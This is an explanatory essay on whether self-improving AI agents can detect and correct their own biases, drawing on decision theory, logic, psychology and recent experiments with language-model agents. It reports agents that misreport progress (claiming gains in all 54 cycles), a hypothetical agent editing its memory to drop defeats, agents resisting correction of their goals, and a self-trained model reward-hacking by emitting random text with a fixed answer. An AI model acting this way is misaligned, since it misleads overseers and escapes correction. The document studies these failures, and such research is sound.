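It isn't obvious which row of the table a real epistemic bias belongs in. If A is wrong only about its odds against B, the bias belongs in the third row. But an agent may also misjudge which rewrite would serve it best given everything it believes, which is a failure to optimise. A bias in self-evaluation can easily be a failure of this kind, in which case the exponential bound applies.

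The bounds describe worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent would do this badly. They assume that the agent can rewrite itself without limit and that no person can correct it. In the example, the agent could choose the successor that fails at step 45 because its margin of error doesn't rule that successor out, but nothing pushes it towards that choice. They also consider an agent that knows how imperfect it is, and note that any reasoning about the imperfection would be subject to the same error.

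### Why the best-looking rewrite disappoints

An agent will usually have several rewrites to choose from, and choosing among them can mislead it even if its judgement is unbiased. Suppose it tests ten rewrites that make no difference to its performance. The test is unbiased but noisy, so each rewrite gets a random score from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of ten such scores is about 1.5 on average. The agent adopts the rewrite with that score and believes that it has improved by about 1.5 standard deviations, although it has not improved.

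The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It gets worse with more options. The best of 100 worthless rewrites looks about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is, and the best of 1,000 looks about 3.2 better. An agent that can generate rewrites quickly is therefore more exposed to it.

The curse can also hide damage. Suppose every available rewrite makes the agent worse by 0.5. The highest-scoring of ten rewrites will still look like an improvement of about 1.0 on average. After ten rounds of picking the best of ten, the agent will think it has gained about 10 when it has lost 5.

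A standard remedy is to treat the score as evidence and combine it with a prior about how good rewrites tend to be. If the rewrites' true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the agent should multiply each score by 0.2, so a score of 1.5 becomes an estimate of 0.3. But the agent's prior may be biased too. An agent that overrates its own ideas might assume a standard deviation of 2, multiply by 0.8 and estimate 1.2.

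Testing the winning rewrite again is safer. The second score has fresh noise, so a worthless rewrite will score 0 on average. This removes the effect of luck but not any bias in the test itself. If the test gives extra marks to rewrites that share the agent's optimism, it will do so again on the second run. The more rewrites the agent searches through, the more likely it is to find one that gets those marks.

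### Can an agent prove that a rewrite is sound?

An agent could avoid noisy tests by requiring proof before it changes itself. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes such a system. It starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. It may rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine doesn't just accept the first small gain it finds. Schmidhuber calls the resulting changes globally optimal for this reason.

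The proofs start from axioms that the designers supply. These describe the hardware, the initial code, the rewards, the resources that computation uses, and whatever the designers know about the environment. Given these axioms, the machine can rule out many mistakes. If it proves that a new procedure gives the same forecasts in half the time, it can install the procedure without risking a hidden bug, provided the hardware works as described.

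If an axiom is false, a valid proof can lead to a harmful change. Suppose A is a Gödel machine that currently accepts the settlement of 50, and its axioms imply that it has a 70% chance of winning a fight with B. It can prove that a rewrite to refuse every settlement would raise its expected gain from 50 to 60. The proof is valid, but A's real chance is 50%, so the rewrite lowers its expected gain to 40.

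*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues more generally that an agent that reasons by proof still has to assume prior probabilities for its observations and for the reliability of its memory. Its proofs about the environment are therefore no more reliable than another agent's statistical calculations.

The designers could give agent A weaker axioms that allow any chance of winning between 0 and 1, and a prior over those chances. A could then learn from its record and prove that a more cautious policy was better. The quality of its beliefs would again depend on the prior and the evidence, as it does for an agent that doesn't use proofs.

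A Gödel machine also makes only the changes it can prove useful, so it would keep any bias whose removal it couldn't prove useful. Some true statements have no proof in a given system, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931, and many others have proofs too long for a real machine to find. Schmidhuber thinks this shouldn't worry anyone, because people could do little with unprovable improvements either, but people often adopt a method because it has worked well in trials, without proof that it will keep working.

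### The Löbian obstacle

A harder problem appears when an agent wants to approve a successor that reasons as it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

1. An agent takes an action only if it has proved, in a formal system T, that the action is safe.
2. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same system, but is better at finding proofs.
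3. It can't check the successor's actions one at a time, because it doesn't know what they will be. It needs to prove a general guarantee: for any action, if T proves that the action is safe, then it is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P.
5. So if T proved the guarantee, it would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. If T proves only truths, it can't prove the guarantee, and the agent can't approve its successor.

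Step 4 has a short proof. Suppose T proves that if P is provable, then P is true. Let S be the sentence "If S is provable, then P is true". From a proof of S, one could get a proof that S is provable, and the two together would give a proof of P. So if S is provable, then P is provable, and by the supposition P is true. But "if S is provable, then P is true" is S itself, so this reasoning has proved S. S is therefore provable, so P is true. T can carry out all of these steps, so T proves P.

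The obstacle applies to agents with perfectly sound reasoning as well as to those with a defect, so it isn't a sign that anything has gone wrong. But it closes off one route to self-correction, since an agent can't use its own logic to certify that its logic as a whole is reliable. The same problem arises outside mathematical proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives it from standard assumptions about knowledge and belief, such as the assumption that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. Most formal models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on logics with these assumptions. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

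An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, because the agent's own system can often prove that the weaker one is sound. But if every generation did this, each could prove less than its parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless line of agents that never fall below a set level of deductive power. Even so, *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that a self-modifying agent can't affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the change. The paper suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

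Simply deciding to trust one's successors doesn't work well. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the procrastination paradox, in which agents that trust their future selves without a reason put off a task forever. For example, an agent might have to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day it doesn't press the button because it trusts that tomorrow's version will. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

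The more recent *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only that a system trust its successor approximately, over a limited period, instead of exact self-verification. This leaves room for self-improvement, but small errors can still pass, and Tětek and colleagues showed how much damage a small margin of error can allow in the long run.

### Trust without proof

The obstacle is less of a problem for an agent that acts on probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. The paper then sketches proofs that certain agents that follow updateless decision theory would never strictly prefer to modify themselves. This theory tells an agent to take the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would be in.

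The proofs need strong assumptions, including that an agent's results depend only on what it does, not on how it is built. For one kind of agent, Demski and colleagues also have to assume that its decisions in different situations fit together well by its own estimate, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

Every expected value in these proofs comes from the agent's own beliefs, so an overconfident agent can meet the conditions as easily as an accurate one. It will then see no reason to change. This stability is valuable if the agent starts out with good judgement, but it also preserves any bias the agent starts out with.

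*Logical Induction* (2016) comes closer to a method of self-correction. It deals with an agent that is unsure about mathematics because it hasn't had time to work everything out. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, a coherent agent must be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

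Their solution treats the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays a dollar if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so an agent that thinks a claim 50% likely will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Traders, which are simple computer programs, look for mispriced shares. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard, but they don't prove that it can do so quickly.

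Suppose the agent prices "this digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for one distant digit after another. About a tenth of the digits are 7s, so a trader that sells a share in each claim takes in 50 cents and pays out 10 on average, and its profits would grow without limit. To be a logical inductor, the agent has to lower its price towards 10 cents, even though it can't yet calculate the digits. It corrects a systematic error in its beliefs without knowing where the error came from.

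Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties from this one requirement. The agent's probabilities converge and become coherent in the long run. It never becomes certain of a claim that it can't prove, so it avoids one way of ending up with a dogmatic prior. It also expects its future beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than its present ones, a form of self-trust that doesn't require it to prove its own soundness.

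These guarantees concern the long run. A trader is allowed to make any finite profit, so the agent can be badly wrong for a very long time and still qualify. The correction also depends on a check outside the agent's judgement. In mathematics, a theorem prover provides this check by continually settling claims, and the traders profit by anticipating its results.

### Who decides what counts as a flaw?

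Proofs and markets both need a standard for judging which beliefs are better, and a self-modifying agent may be able to change its standards. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss a similar problem in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a capable AI to repair its flaws, but only "according to its current conception of what counts as a 'flaw.'"

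Their argument is about goals. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined doesn't necessarily become kinder, and may just become more dangerous. An AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably doesn't want to care about it either, so it has no reason to make itself care. They also compare self-reinforcing changes to drug addiction, where some people start using drugs and are then never willing or able to turn back.

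Everitt and colleagues support this claim for goals. Their realistic agent judges every change by its current utility function, and they note that it will resist designers who try to correct a mistake in that function. No observation can show such an agent that its goals are false, because goals don't predict anything.

Beliefs, unlike goals, lead to predictions that can turn out wrong. If the serial killer thinks the police will never catch him, an arrest will prove him wrong, though it won't change what he wants. An agent also has a reason to correct false beliefs whatever its goals are. It can therefore discover a flaw in its beliefs that is missing from its current view of itself, so the claim doesn't apply to beliefs as it stands.

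But the agent still has to decide what an unexpected outcome means. When a school takes 40 weeks to build and the planner expected 32, the planner can conclude that its estimate was too short, that the weather was exceptional, or that someone recorded the dates wrongly. Each would explain the mismatch, so the planner chooses between them using the standards it already has, and a bias can affect those standards too.

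A rule for handling evidence can even make experience strengthen a false belief. In the earlier example, A was 95% sure that its long-run win rate was 70% and gave the remaining 5% to the correct rate, 50%. Suppose A decides that half of its defeats are flukes and rewrites its memory to leave out every second one. It won 10 of its first 20 disputes, but it now remembers 10 wins and 5 losses.

| A's record | Probability of the correct rate, counting every defeat | Probability of the correct rate, counting half of them |
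|---|---|---|
| No disputes yet | 5% | 5% |
| 10 wins in 20 | 23% | 2% |
| 50 wins in 100 | Over 99% | 0.1% |

A loses its bias when it uses the full record. When it uses the edited one, in which it does win about two-thirds of the time, each new batch of disputes makes it more certain of its mistake. This is the closest equivalent in beliefs to the addict's spiral. A self-modifying agent can stop counting the outcomes that would otherwise contradict its beliefs.

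### How good would the starting point have to be?

A defender of the argument can reply that these examples involve badly designed agents. An agent with only mild biases would make mostly good corrections, which would make its biases milder still and its next corrections better. On this view, self-modification only has to work for agents with a good enough starting point.

The reply is plausible, and the simple model of a biased judge shows what it requires. Suppose again that the agent removes 30% of its bias each round, but its judgement now improves as the bias shrinks. The share it adds back is 4% for every point of bias, so it adds back 20% at 5 points and 40% at 10 points.

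| Bias at the start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 9.6 | 24 |

At 7.5 points of bias, the agent adds exactly as much bias as it removes. Below that threshold the defender is right and the bias shrinks, while above it the bias grows, in both cases at an increasing rate. If each point of bias corrupted the agent's judgement only half as much, the threshold would be 15 points. How much bias an agent can have and still be "good enough" therefore depends on how much each point interferes with correction.

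Whether an agent corrects its errors may also depend on how often its checks go wrong. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* studies small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on reasoning problems that involve no natural language. The networks check their own solutions and try again if they find a fault. The paper proves that this procedure guarantees better results if the checking errors stay within certain bounds. The same kind of condition should apply when an agent checks a rewrite of itself, though that is harder to study.

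Suppose an agent considers 1,000 rewrites of itself. One hundred would help it, and each of the other 900 would do as much harm as a helpful one does good. If its self-evaluation accepts 90% of the helpful rewrites, the agent gains overall as long as it accepts fewer than 10% of the harmful ones. Later, after the agent has made most of the easy improvements, perhaps only 10 rewrites in 1,000 would help. It must then accept fewer than about 0.9% of the harmful ones to gain overall. A self-evaluation that was good enough in the early rounds can therefore do damage in later ones, unless the self-evaluation also improves or the agent learns to stop rewriting itself.

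It also matters whether the harmful rewrites that get through all share the agent's optimism, because only random errors tend to cancel.

A good enough start would also need a prior that doesn't rule out the truth, and evidence that bears on the agent's errors. The agent would have to keep getting that evidence, so it couldn't delete its exploration, as the planner did, or its defeats, as A did. Some agents will meet all these conditions, but an agent can't tell from its own judgement whether it is one of them. In the last example, the agents that start at 7 and 8 points both approve every change they make and expect to be improving.

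They could find out from outcomes they cannot edit. Suppose each agent has a record of 1,000 fights like the one it expects next, and compares the share it won with the share it predicted it would win. This measures its bias to within about 3 points. That is too imprecise to show whether the bias is above or below 7.5 points, but an agent with a measured bias of 8 points doesn't need to know. It can subtract 8 points from its next estimate, which will remove most of the bias in one step. With only 20 fights on record, the same measurement could be off by more than 20 points.

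## Do capable reasoners catch their own errors in practice?

About 100 errors remained however often the building planner repeated its review, because the habit that caused them also affected the review. That overlap was an assumption of the example. Psychologists have run experiments for more than twenty years to test whether people have the same problem, and computer scientists have more recently run them on language models. In the experiments below, the reasoner checks its work without retraining or rewriting itself.

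### Seeing bias in other people

Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), asked 24 Stanford students to rate how strongly they and the average American showed each of eight biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. Stanford students might be less biased than most Americans, so 30 students in the next year's class compared themselves with their classmates instead. The gap shrank to 5.05 against 5.85. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco's airport found the same pattern.

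The second survey also covered the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a job will take, which is the building planner's bias. The students did not claim to be less prone to it than their classmates. Pronin and colleagues think people admit to a failing if they eventually see its effects. A writer who promises a manuscript by October and is still working on it in late November can hardly miss the error, but no such event exposes a flattering explanation of a bad exam result. They add, partly from their own experience, that admitting to the planning fallacy doesn't seem to stop people from finishing manuscripts late again.

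Telling people about a bias did not help much either. In another study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, including dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70–80% of people rate themselves this way, and predicted how they would score on the most objective measures available. Only 19 of the 79 expected a less flattering result. Most of the others said their ratings were accurate, and some said they had been too modest.

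If the 91 students were typical of their university, only about 45 of them would be in its better half. Around 34 of the 79 were therefore wrong, many more than the 19 who admitted any bias.

People notice bias more readily in others than in themselves. Pronin and colleagues gave 20 pairs of students a fake test of social intelligence, then told one randomly chosen student in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid than their partner did. On a scale from 1 to 7, students in these pairs rated the score's influence at 4.30 on their partner's opinion of the test and 3.57 on their own. When the researchers asked about a "self-protective" tendency instead, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

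These were small studies, but their main result has held up. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of them with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. Participants rated themselves as less biased than others by about one standard deviation (range of error 0.67 to 1.33). Unlike the Stanford students, they also claimed to have fewer visible failings, such as procrastination, but that gap was only a third of a standard deviation. People seem to be more honest, though not fully honest, about failings whose effects they can see.

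### Does ability reduce the blind spot?

More capable students were no better at seeing their own biases in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012), so the paper does not support the argument for self-correction. The paper, whose first study had 482 undergraduates, compared the size of each student's blind spot with university entrance test scores, a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, and questionnaires about thinking style. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) recounts that higher scores on all of these measures went with a larger blind spot. The students who claimed to be less biased than others generally did no better on tests of the biases themselves.

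In a 2015 study, Irene Scopelliti and colleagues instead found no relation with verbal test scores and a slight tendency for people with higher mathematics scores to have smaller blind spots. Both groups of researchers had relied on participants to report their own scores, which they may have overstated. Mandel and colleagues therefore tested the ability of 1,057 people directly. In both of their experiments, the correlation between ability and the size of the blind spot was 0.20. This is weak, with ability accounting for only about 4% of the differences between people. But more able people again tended to have larger blind spots, which is evidence against the idea that ability cures the problem.

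The second experiment tested whether able people claim less bias because they have less, by measuring six biases as well as asking about them. More able participants were less prone to three of the six. For instance, an irrelevant number had less effect on their estimates. They were just as prone as others to the remaining three, including the self-serving bias. For five of the six, participants with a larger blind spot about a bias were no less prone to it. The exception was the halo effect, in which one good quality makes a person's other qualities look better.

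Mandel and colleagues also doubt that the blind spot is mainly a failure of self-knowledge. Researchers in these studies usually first tell participants that people show a certain bias. Participants who then rate the average respondent as biased are only agreeing with what they were told, and it doesn't follow that they themselves are biased. In the first experiment, 74% of participants placed others above the midpoint of the scale and 50% placed themselves there. This explanation fitted the data best of the three that Mandel and colleagues tested. It may well account for part of the gap in ratings, but it doesn't show that the 34 or so Stanford students were right to think they were better than average.

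These results are weak evidence about AI. The participants had a few minutes, little to gain from an honest answer, and no access to the processes that produced their judgements. An AI could log every decision, and it could answer the same question a thousand times with one irrelevant detail changed, which would expose some biases that nobody could find by introspection. A correlation among people also may not hold for systems whose abilities lie far outside the human range. The studies do show that solving problems and spotting one's own biases are separate skills, so the claim that self-improving AIs will detect their own biases needs separate evidence.

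### Language models reviewing their own answers

Early experiments with language models gave evidence against the claim that capable reasoners catch their own errors. Jie Huang and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), asked models to review their answers and change any that were wrong, without telling them which ones were wrong. GPT-4's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89% after two, because it changed more correct answers to wrong ones than it fixed. Some earlier studies had reported gains from self-review, but the researchers in those studies had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising.

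Those models are several generations old, and developers have since trained models to review their reasoning before they answer. Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) suggests why this training matters. Tsui planted errors in the reasoning of 14 models without such training, and also showed them the same errors as someone else's work. On average, the models failed to correct about 64% of the errors in their own reasoning that they could correct in someone else's. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference, so the models had the ability to find the mistake but weren't using it.

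Tsui thinks the cause may be that people rarely write down a mistake and then correct it in the same text, so models trained to imitate human writing see few examples of self-correction. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives models this practice, because a model that catches its mistake gets the reward. If this is right, newer models learned much of their skill at self-correction from an external check during training. The skill may carry over to questions that no program can check, but good results in mathematics don't show that it does.

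### Error signals a model does not report

A model's internal activity can contain better information about its mistakes than the model gives when asked. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from that activity whether an answer was correct. On one dataset, the classifier scored 0.85 and the model's own assessment scored 0.74, while guessing would score 0.5. A score of 0.85 means roughly that, given one correct answer and one incorrect answer, the classifier would rank the correct one higher 85% of the time.

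Agolli distinguishes between the information a system contains, the information it uses to reach conclusions, and the information it can use to assess itself. The classifier shows only that the first kind exists. Researchers had to train it on answers they had already marked as right or wrong, and classifiers trained on one kind of question did poorly on others. To use this information, a model would need a similar set of marked answers for each kind of question.

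Models have some access to their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic inserted the pattern of activity for a concept into a model while it was running, then asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model he tested detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. A bias that has shaped a model since training might be harder to notice than an inserted concept, because the model has no unbiased state to compare it with. The most capable models did best, though, so this limit could shrink as models improve.

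### When nobody asks for a review

Huang and colleagues told their models when to review their answers. An agent that works unattended also has to notice when something needs review. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested this with recent AI agents that write a program to do a job, improve it over many trial runs, and then leave it to run on its own. The jobs were two arcade games, a survival game called Craftax, adding and removing servers as demand changed, and compiling a daily report from a set of apps.

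The researchers told the agents to write down every assumption their program relied on, along with a check that would run at each step. If the environment contradicted an assumption often enough, the program raised an alarm. Once the programs scored well, the researchers froze them and changed something about their environment, such as what an action did or how late a piece of information arrived. Most of these changes came from sessions that had never seen the programs. The researchers kept only changes that left the job possible, and counted a program as failing if it lost more than half its original performance.

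The table gives results for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using the model gpt-6.1-sol. The last column is for a simple rule that raises an alarm when a program's successes fall below half their usual number.

| Job | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 55% | 9% |
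| Managing servers | 25 | 64% | 8% |
| Daily report | 28 | 89% | Program can't see its results |
| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 0% | 25% |

The checks also raised alarms in 21% of Seaquest episodes where nothing had changed, so they were not simply too cautious to raise them. Six other models, including Anthropic's Claude, missed 65% of failures when managing servers. When Cao and colleagues had Codex write 16 new programs for the daily report, the programs' checks missed 95% of failures.

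Codex could fix most of the failures when the researchers called it back after each one without saying what had changed. Of the failures that had raised no alarm, it repaired 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in server management and all 55 in the daily report. These counts include programs written without checks. Codex could also recognise failures in hindsight. Given unlabelled records, it classified the environment as changed in all 120 episodes from failing Seaquest programs and in none of the 80 episodes where it had not changed.

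In the game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers. One of Codex's programs checked that the number of divers aboard rose by one whenever the submarine reached a diver. Then a change made the divers swim away, so the submarine never reached one. Rescues fell to zero without triggering an alarm, because Codex had only considered that a rescue might fail after the submarine reached a diver.

Adding 32 statistics from the program's own records to the checks cut the share of failures missed from 52% to 4% in Seaquest and from 65% to 4% in managing servers (across all seven models). The researchers picked the 32 at random, which may be why they worked so well, since a random choice doesn't depend on the check writer's ideas about what could go wrong. But more coverage is not always better. When the researchers told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number in Seaquest, its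 monitors caught every failure but also raised an alarm in 99.8% of unchanged episodes.

The undetected failures greatly reduced the programs' value. Cao and colleagues used the recorded repairs to simulate ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before the fourth day. For the Seaquest programs that failed, total value was 35% of normal if nobody ever called the agent to make repairs, 46% if the program's own checks called it, and 86% if someone called it on the day of the change. Better repairs helped little while failures went unnoticed. Replacing Codex with a perfect repairer, while keeping the same checks, added only one percentage point.

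### What the agent did once it knew why the checks mattered

For most of the jobs, the original instructions did not say that the program would run unattended or that an alarm would bring the agent back. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining this and warning that if the program failed without triggering an alarm, it would keep failing. They predicted that Codex's checks would still miss many failures.

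They were wrong. In Seaquest, new programs missed 6% of failures, down from 69%, while false alarms about programs that still worked after a change rose only from 11% to 12%. All 16 programs now checked that rescues kept happening within a certain time, which no earlier program had done. In the daily report, the share of failures missed fell from 95% to zero.

This is good evidence for the self-correction argument. Codex could already write checks that worked, but the improvement process gave it no reason to. The process kept whichever version of a program scored best, regardless of the quality of the checks. An agent that wanted its programs to keep working would have had a reason to write good checks from the start.

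But the researchers supplied the key idea, that failures go unrepaired when nobody notices them. An agent correcting itself would have to think of that unprompted, and Codex did not, even though it had been told that a check that never fails in a changed game is useless. The original instructions for the daily report even stated that the program would run on its own with nobody checking the result. The explanation also did little for weaker models. Three open models given it for the daily report still missed 84%, 87% and 100% of failures. So this kind of self-monitoring does seem to improve with capability, whereas the blind spot in people does not shrink with ability.

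The exact percentages are uncertain. Five of the changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures, counting programs without checks, and some of the other jobs involved only a few programs. When Cao and colleagues pooled the results for all models and allowed for this, the daily report was the only job where they could be confident that the checks missed more than half of the failures. These failures also began with a change in the world, so at first the program only lacked information. It resembled a biased reasoner later, when its checks kept passing even though its records showed that it was failing.

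### Agents that report progress every time

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an AI agent repeatedly change a product and judge whether each change had made it better. The true measure came from simulated users that the agent could not access. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measure stayed the same or fell.

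The agent gave this verdict whether or not it was right, so the verdict carried no information. The agent could have said it didn't know, though its optimism isn't surprising, since an agent presumably proposes only changes it expects to work. When the agent's own verdict decided which changes to keep, the process kept all of them, and later changes reduced the best result it had reached by 19%.

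Park and Choi then gave the decision to a stronger judge that read the whole product, the latest change and its own past verdicts, but could not see how users responded. It rejected 38% of the real improvements, and 44% of the changes it accepted had made things worse. On a second task, where the product itself showed whether it met the specification, the same judge accepted no false improvements. The judge was evidently competent, and failed on the first task because it couldn't see the evidence it needed.

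Results improved when a process with access to the simulated users decided which changes to keep. The final result averaged 110 when the agent learned only whether each change had succeeded, and 113 when it also saw the measurements. Most of the benefit came from discarding the bad changes, which requires no insight into why the agent misjudged them. This was a pilot with one agent, so the percentages may not hold for other agents or products. The result is consistent with Cao and colleagues' findings, since their simple rule also relied on observed results.

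### Does a second model help?

A fresh copy of the same model is the easiest second checker to find, but it may not check work much better than the original does. Cao and colleagues asked Codex to write a separate monitor for its finished Seaquest programs, and gave the same task to new Codex sessions. The monitors from the original sessions missed 27% of failures, and those from the new sessions missed 33%. Asking for a separate monitor gave far better results than the original checks, but having a new session write it brought no further gain.

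A model may also overrate work that resembles its own. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models could recognise their own writing when acting as judges, and that the better a model was at this, the more it favoured its own writing. The preference alone is weak evidence of bias, since the model's own writing may be better. The link with recognition is more worrying, because whether the judge wrote a text has no bearing on the text's quality.

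Choosing a model from a different company should reduce this problem, but different models still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers.

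Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 four-option questions wrong, and an agent accepts an answer whenever they agree. If their errors were independent and they chose at random among the wrong options, both would be wrong on about 4 questions and would give the same wrong answer on about 1. But if the models tended to fail on the same questions, they might both be wrong on 12 and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, so the agent would accept about 7 wrong answers. The second model would still be useful, because its disagreement would expose about 13 of the first model's 20 errors. But where the models shared a misconception, their agreement would make the agent more confident in a wrong answer.

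Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 programs that different people had written separately to the same specification. Across a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. The programmers had found the same parts of the task difficult.

Two sources of evidence can be more independent than two reasoners. In the daily report, Codex's programs couldn't view their results, so they couldn't use a rule like the one about rescues. Once Codex knew what the checks were for, it had its programs send separate requests to the apps and compare the replies. These programs failed 122 times under the researchers' changes, and their checks caught every failure.

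## What happens when AI systems improve themselves by their own judgement?

If a model misses a mistake when reviewing an answer, the mistake affects only that answer, but if the model then trains on the answers it approved, the mistake can spread to later ones. Researchers have built many systems that change based on their own judgements, and these show more directly how repeated self-evaluation affects a bias.

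### How the loop works

Most of these systems repeat four steps:

1. Generate: the system produces candidates, such as answers to a problem or edits to its own code.
2. Judge: the system, another model or a test scores them.
3. Select: the system keeps the candidates with the best scores.
4. Update: the system changes its weights, instructions or code so that it will produce more candidates like those it kept.

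A bias can enter at any step. If the building planner never suggests that a delay was its own fault, no judge can approve that explanation. If the judge overrates explanations that blame the weather, it will approve too many of them. Selection and updating then amplify either error.

Suppose the planner blames the weather in half of its explanations, and these are right no more often than the others. Its judge passes 60% of the weather explanations and 40% of the others, so weather explanations make up 60% of those that pass. If the planner learns to write explanations in that proportion, weather explanations will make up 69% of those that pass in the next round. Their share reaches 88% after five rounds and 98% after ten, even though the judge is no more biased than it was at the start. If the judge slightly preferred true explanations instead, their share would grow in the same way.

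*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) divides the self-improvement loop into diagnosing a limitation, proposing a change, evaluating it and implementing it. The paper uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for systems that can also revise this procedure. If such a system changes its own evaluation criteria, its score may rise only because the score now measures something else.

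Developers have practical reasons to let models do the judging. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) explains that expert feedback is expensive, fixed tests soon go out of date, and people may have little left to teach a model that has reached their level. Early systems needed more human help. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules.

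### Training on the most common answer

A model can judge itself by answering a question many times and treating its most common answer as correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a small language model built for mathematics. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. Solutions that reached the most common answer earned a reward of 1, and the rest earned 0. Training then made the rewarded solutions more likely, without using an answer key.

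At first this worked very well. The researchers used three sets of training problems and tested the model on competition problems from outside those sets. With each set, the model's accuracy peaked at about double its level before training. With two of the sets, that peak was as good as the result of training on the real answers.

A hypothetical example shows how a model can improve by training on its own votes. Suppose it answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, it gives the right answer 70% of the time. On the other 40, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 70% of the time. Training continues until the model always gives the rewarded answer.

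| | Correct before training | Correct after training on its most common answer | Correct after training on the real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 questions it usually gets right | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 questions it usually gets wrong | 20% | 0% | Up to 100% |
| All 100 questions | 50% | 60% | Up to 100% |

Majority voting raises the total score because some of the model's errors are random, and voting cancels those. On the 40 questions where the model's most common answer is wrong, training removes the correct answers it used to give occasionally. The trained model gives the same answer every time, so it scores perfectly when measured by agreement among its own answers.

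The third training set, called DAPO, contained more than 17,000 difficult problems. The model's accuracy on this set rose for roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward it gave itself jumped. It had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem, which earned the maximum reward because the reward measured only agreement between answers. A model trained on the correct answers kept improving slowly. Longer training on one of the other sets produced a similar collapse. In terms of the simple model of a biased judge, the loop at first removed more error than it added, and later did the reverse.

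Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to limit the damage:

- They could stop training at the peak by checking the model on a small set of problems with known answers. One per cent of DAPO, or about 170 problems, was enough.
- They could take the most common answers from the original model and never update them. This kept training stable and worked about as well as the original method at its best. But the original model's systematic mistakes stay in the labels.
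- They could train only on the easiest third of the problems. The model then kept improving for much longer, and did about as well as one trained on the real answers to the full set.

The last result gives some support to the self-correction argument. One way to choose the easy problems was to take those on which the model's answers were most consistent, which requires no outside answers. So consistency can sometimes show where a model's judgement is good enough to learn from. This fails if the model is also consistent on many questions that it gets wrong.

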